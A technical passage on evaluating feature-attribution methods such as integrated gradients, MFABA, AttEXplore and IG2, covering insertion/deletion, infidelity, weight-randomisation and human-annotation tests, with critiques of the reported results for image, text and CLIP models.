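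If ABE's figures are right, the path adds very little in MFABA. On Inception-v3, MFABA beats integrated gradients by 0.218 on insertion, and the plain gradient alone accounts for 0.212 of that gain. Its share is similar on ResNet-50 and VGG16. On MaxViT-T the path seems to hurt, since MFABA does worse than the plain gradient on both tests. When Zhu and colleagues used RetinaNet for object detection, the plain gradient also did slightly better than MFABA on both tests.

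AttEXplore and ISA are further ahead of the plain gradient, by 0.086 and 0.190 on Inception-v3. Some of AttEXplore's lead may come from averaging over altered copies. SmoothGrad, which averages without a path, beats AttEXplore on both tests on MaxViT-T, though not on Inception-v3. ABE does not include the control that would separate the effect of averaging from that of the path. That control is the absolute averaged gradient over AttEXplore's own altered copies, taken at the original image.

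Ranking by signed credit may also lower the insertion score of integrated gradients, because their credits include evidence against the class. Ranking by absolute value would show how much of the low score comes from the sign and how much from the straight path.

### The same tests on text

With a GRU, a recurrent network, classifying film reviews from IMDb, the order of the methods is very different:

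| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.902 | 0.102 |
| Fast approximation to integrated gradients | 0.902 | 0.100 |
| MFABA | 0.894 | 0.573 |
| Plain gradient map | 0.903 | 0.608 |
| AttEXplore | 0.896 | 0.632 |
| AGI | 0.667 | 0.902 |

Most insertion scores are almost equal, but deletion scores differ sharply between methods. Removing the top words from integrated gradients changes the answer, while removing MFABA's top words has little effect. This is probably because integrated gradients for text usually start from zero word vectors, so they measure something close to the effect of removing a word. Sign steps measure sensitivity to small changes in each word's vector, which don't correspond to any actual edit of the review.

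The similarity between method and test may also inflate integrated gradients' scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a feature, should in theory be impossible to beat when the test tracks the predicted probability. The paper instead measures how often the prediction flips as tokens are removed 5 percent at a time. This reverses the scales, so higher deletion scores and lower insertion scores are better.

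AGI's insertion score is well below its deletion score, as you would expect if it ranked words in reverse order of importance. If both tests replaced missing words in the same way, reversing AGI's ranking would give it 0.902 on insertion and 0.667 on deletion.

### When other researchers rerun the tests

Yavari and colleagues tested several of the same methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. On Inception-v3 they got insertion scores of 0.168 for integrated gradients, 0.414 for AGI and 0.424 for AttEXplore, all about 0.15 to 0.2 below ABE's. On ResNet-50 and VGG16, AGI scored slightly higher than AttEXplore, the reverse of ABE's order. Both sets of results show a large gap between integrated gradients and the two adversarial methods, but small differences between methods were not consistent. Scores from different papers therefore shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

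The results for Yavari and colleagues' own method, FAMPE, show how picking the best score for each image can create a lead. FAMPE modifies AttEXplore by varying coarse patterns and fine detail separately, with a setting α for the balance between them. Yavari and colleagues tried eleven values of α on every image and kept the best insertion score for each, which gave an average of 0.480 on Inception-v3, against 0.424 for AttEXplore. Keeping the best of eleven scores would raise the average even for random maps. With one value of α for all images, FAMPE's best average was 0.422. At a fixed setting, it also lost to AttEXplore on ResNet-50 and VGG16 and won only on MaxViT-T.

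### Adapting the tests to a similarity score

A class probability falls close to zero once the object has gone, but a similarity may not. If a photograph and caption have a similarity of 0.8 and a blank image still has 0.2, then only 0.6 is available to lose. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which explains the answers of a vision-language model, handles the same problem with log-likelihoods by rescaling them linearly between the blank and the original image. For a similarity s, this gives

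rescaled score = (s − s_blank) / (s_original − s_blank)

A photograph whose similarity has dropped to 0.5 then scores 0.5, halfway between the two ends. *Saliency-R1* reports results after changing 5, 15 and 30 percent of the pixels instead of a single area under the curve, which is more informative because most users care about the top of the ranking. If a blank image matches the caption almost as well as the photograph does, the division magnifies noise. It is safer to leave such pairs out and report how many there were.

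The replacement for missing pixels should suit the images. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) measures how the similarity between two handwriting samples changes as it removes pixels from one of them. It alters only the black pixels, since deleting blank paper would change nothing, and compares each curve with one from removing pixels in random order.

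For CLIP, it also helps to track the scores of a few unrelated captions during deletion. If removing the top pixels lowers the similarity to "a dog on a beach" and to "a plate of pasta" by the same amount, the drop is probably due to general damage to the photograph rather than the loss of evidence for the caption being explained.

Researchers working on image-text pairs often use *confidence drop* and *confidence increase* instead of full curves. Zhu and colleagues describe them only in words, but the usual procedure is to scale the map to run from 0 to 1, multiply the photograph by it and compute the similarity again:

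confidence drop = average of max(0, s_original − s_masked)

confidence increase = share of pairs with s_masked > s_original

A low drop means the highlighted part is enough to keep the match. A high increase means hiding the rest often improves the match. The same measures work for the caption, with the map applied to its words.

ABE's results for CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions, are as follows:

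| Method | Image drop (lower is better) | Image increase, % | Text drop (lower is better) | Text increase, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2IB | 1.12 | 39.30 | 1.71 | 37.40 |
| RISE | 1.42 | 28.80 | 0.80 | 43.95 |
| Chefer et al. | 2.01 | 33.65 | 0.93 | 45.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.11 | 20.20 | 1.80 | 34.40 |
| Plain gradient map | 10.44 | 2.95 | 1.07 | 40.05 |
| Fast approximation to integrated gradients | 10.51 | 2.90 | 0.97 | 41.25 |

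RISE averages the effects of random masks, and Chefer et al. combine attention weights with gradients. M2IB performs best on images but worse than the plain gradient on text, so the results don't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that it performs best overall. Their table has no row for MFABA or any other sign-step method, so it provides no evidence about how well these methods explain CLIP, even though their discussion lists MFABA among the weaker methods.

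The plain gradient's poor image results may come partly from the measure. A map with a few very bright pixels turns nearly the whole photograph black, which lowers the similarity even if those pixels matter most. A map equal to 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect drop of zero. Keeping the same share of pixels for every method, such as the top 30 percent, removes the advantage of maps that keep more of the photograph.

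### Infidelity

Insertion and deletion ignore the size of the credits. *Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, checks whether the numbers predict what happens to the score. For random changes I to the input and an attribution φ, it is

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The term φ·I is the change the map predicts, and the bracket contains the actual change. Lower scores are better, and zero would mean every prediction was exact.

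This formula treats φ as a list of slopes, but path credits are slopes multiplied by displacements. In the earlier investment forecast, integrated gradients give the first investment of 1,000 euros a credit of 1,050 euros. Removing 100 euros from that investment lowers the forecast by 105 euros, but φ·I would be 105,000. Dividing each credit by its displacement restores the slope of 1.05 and gives the correct answer of 105.

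A simpler version for path methods sets random groups of pixels to their baseline values and compares the change in score with the sum of those pixels' credits. If the group contains every pixel, this is the completeness check.

Even a good map won't have zero infidelity on most models, because the effect of changing several dimensions together often differs from the sum of their separate effects. Take the score x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Moving either dimension to the baseline lowers the score by 1, and so does moving both. Integrated gradients give each dimension 1/2, and their average squared error over these three changes is 1/6. Credits of 2/3 each violate completeness but reduce the error to 1/9. Sarpong and Commey report Yeh and colleagues' general result that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a smoothed version of the gradient around the input, so the measure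 is biased toward that kind of map.

ABE's infidelity scores seem to favour the adversarial methods, with 20.78 for MFABA and 4.82 for ISA on Inception-v3, against 88.76 for integrated gradients. But on MaxViT-T, eight very different methods, including Grad-CAM, all score between 0.56 and 0.59, as we would expect if their credits were close to zero. With φ = 0, infidelity is the average squared change in score, which doesn't depend on the map. Sign-step credits get smaller as the path gets shorter, so a short path can have low infidelity simply because its credits predict almost no change.

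The infidelity measure would be usable if the table included a row for a map of zeros and each map were multiplied by the constant that gives it the lowest infidelity. The multiplication would make the comparison depend on the maps' patterns and not on their scale.

Yeh and colleagues also measure stability by the largest change in the map when the input moves a small distance. Sarpong and Commey cite attacks that change gradient-based maps drastically while leaving the prediction almost the same. Recomputing a few maps after adding faint random noise to the image takes little compute and can show whether the same thing happens without an attacker.

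### Randomising the model's weights

If a map explains what a model has learned, the map should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues' test of this, described in Sarpong and Commey's survey, replaces the model's weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and recomputes the map after each change. A companion test compares maps from a model trained on shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels.

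Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed both tests. Its maps can look sharp and convincing because they follow the edges in the photograph. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients passed both. The survey lists no results for MFABA, AttEXplore or other sign-step methods, so users have to run the tests themselves.

A sign path should have the same reach before and after the model's weights are randomised. A random model may change its label after one step or never, and a path of a different length would change the map for reasons unrelated to the weights. The two maps can be compared by rank correlation or by the overlap of their top 10 percent of pixels. The map counts as unchanged if the two agree about as closely as maps from two runs on the intact model with slightly different step sizes.

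Sign steps have an advantage over integrated gradients in this test because they move every pixel by the same amount, except where clipping stops them. Integrated gradients multiply each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so an outline of the photograph can remain in the attributions even when the weights are random.

Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order would also pass.

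### Data with known answers

The simplest test uses a linear score with known weights. As derived earlier, T sign steps must give each dimension a credit of ηT|wᵢ|, so any other result means the code has a bug. This test doesn't measure how well the method explains a deep network.

Planting a shortcut makes for a more demanding test. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which Bastings and colleagues add chosen words to a text classifier's training data so that the words reveal the label. They confirm that the trained model relies on those words, then check whether the attribution ranks them near the top. With CLIP, one could add a small blue square to every training photograph whose caption mentions a dog. After fine-tuning, pasting the square onto other photographs should raise their similarity to "a dog". If it does, a faithful map should highlight the square.

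The result applies to shortcuts like a blue square. A method that finds the square may still miss a model's reliance on the background, which has no sharp edges and covers much of the image.

Synthetic tables of numbers allow more precise answers. Zhuo and Ge tested IG2 on XAI-BENCH, a benchmark whose features come from a known distribution, with a small three-layer network as the model. Their results include a random attribution:

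| Measure | Random | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | Expected IG | KernelSHAP | IG2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with each feature's effect | −0.033 | 0.349 | 0.342 | 0.596 | 0.370 | 0.610 |
| Monotonicity | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.463 | 0.470 | 0.435 | 0.486 |
| Remove and retrain | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.377 |
| Correlation with Shapley values | −0.060 | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.814 | 0.901 | 0.833 |
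| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

Expected IG averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. IG2 has the highest correlation with the features' measured effects, but Expected IG comes within 0.014 of it using straight paths. This suggests that realistic baselines provide most of the improvement. IG2 does worse than ordinary integrated gradients on infidelity.

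The methods' monotonicity scores are close, but the row is nearly worthless because random credits do better than integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. The Shapley row has a "known answer" only in a limited sense. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which features can be added, and KernelSHAP, which does best on this row, is designed to estimate Shapley values.

### Agreement with human annotations

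If people have outlined the object in an image, we can measure how much of a map's credit falls inside the outline. The *pointing game* checks only whether the highest-ranked pixel falls inside. Other measures use the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the outlined region, or the probability that a pixel inside the region ranks above one outside.

On that last measure, Zhuo and Ge report ImageNet scores of 0.805 for IG2, 0.747 for KernelSHAP, 0.536 for integrated gradients and 0.482 for the plain gradient, where 0.5 is chance. IG2 also had the best insertion score, 0.656, compared with 0.476 for integrated gradients.

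Henry and colleagues got much weaker results for IG2. On Inception-v3, the network Zhuo and Ge used, IG2's insertion-type score was 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 for integrated gradients. IG2 did better than integrated gradients on ResNet-50 but worse on MobileNetV2, and they left it out of their transformer test because it gave no meaningful maps there. The gap was largest on lung scans with nodules marked by radiologists, where the top pixel fell inside the nodule in 94 percent of cases for integrated gradients and 34 percent for IG2. Both teams used the second-to-last layer and random references, but IG2's step size and length need tuning for each dataset, so poor settings may explain some of the difference.

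On the same scans, SIGMA had a higher insertion-type score than integrated gradients, 0.76 against 0.72, but hit the nodule only 58 percent of the time. These results are compatible because a classifier can respond to tissue around a nodule, or to some quirk of the scanner, and a faithful map would then highlight areas outside the radiologists' marks. Sarpong and Commey warn that localisation scores do not separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, or agreement with what a person would expect. High agreement is useful evidence only if separate tests have shown that the model relies on the marked region.

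### Masked images are unlike the training data

Covering a dog's head in a photograph with a grey patch removes the head, but it also adds an object that no training photograph contained. If the score falls, either change could be responsible. Sarpong and Commey report Hooker and colleagues' argument that the added object could account for all of an attribution's apparent success in such tests.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new model on the masked images. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion, the deleted pixels carried information that the new model could not get from the remaining ones. The new model is familiar with masked images, but the test needs a full training run for each attribution method and each level of masking. It also tests a different model from the one being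 explained. If a photograph contains two equally good cues and the original model uses only one, the retrained model can switch to the other, and a faithful map will look useless.

Filling the gap with a generative model keeps the image realistic, but one then has to check that model too, because it may paint another dog's head into the gap. Changing the replacement colour or blurring the gap doesn't solve the problem, because *Back to the Baseline* found that replacements that remove information more effectively also push images outside the familiar range sooner. Running the test with several replacements at least shows whether the ranking of methods depends on which one is used.

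For sign-step maps, the endpoint of the path is a more natural replacement. Deletion then moves the top-ranked pixels to their endpoint values, and insertion starts at the endpoint and restores the original values. No pixel changes by more than the path can move it, so there are no grey holes, and the test uses the same change that the attribution describes. But the endpoint is itself an adversarial image and may differ from the training images in less visible ways. For a fair comparison, all the methods should use the same endpoint, including the random and plain-gradient controls.

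### Do adversarial paths highlight fragile features?

As Zhuo and Ge warned, adversarial endpoints are often unrealistic, so a contrast with one may explain little about the real classes. Henry and colleagues give an example from SIGMA, whose paths also end where the model loses confidence. A classifier labelled the altered versions of a goldfish photograph as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark and a hammerhead, but in a two-dimensional plot of the network's internal features, none of them was near the real examples of its new class.

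Zhu and colleagues defend these paths by arguing that a small change with a large effect must involve features essential to the decision. This is convincing as a claim about the model. If a faint texture can change the model's answer, a map that hid this would be less faithful. But the features that can change an answer may not be the ones that produced it. For example, a model may recognise a dog by its head, yet change its answer when the grass around the dog is slightly altered.

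The insertion test partly addresses this concern, because it restores the pixels' original values and contains no adversarial change. AGI and AttEXplore score far above integrated gradients on the convolutional networks, so the pixels they rank highest carry ordinary evidence for the class. The text results suggest the opposite, because removing the words that MFABA and AttEXplore rank highest often doesn't change the answer.

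One can test whether AttEXplore's transferable steps avoid fragile features by computing an attribution map on one network and running the insertion test with another. If the top pixels restore the class on both networks, they show features that the networks share. If they restore it only on the original network, they may reflect a weakness of that network.
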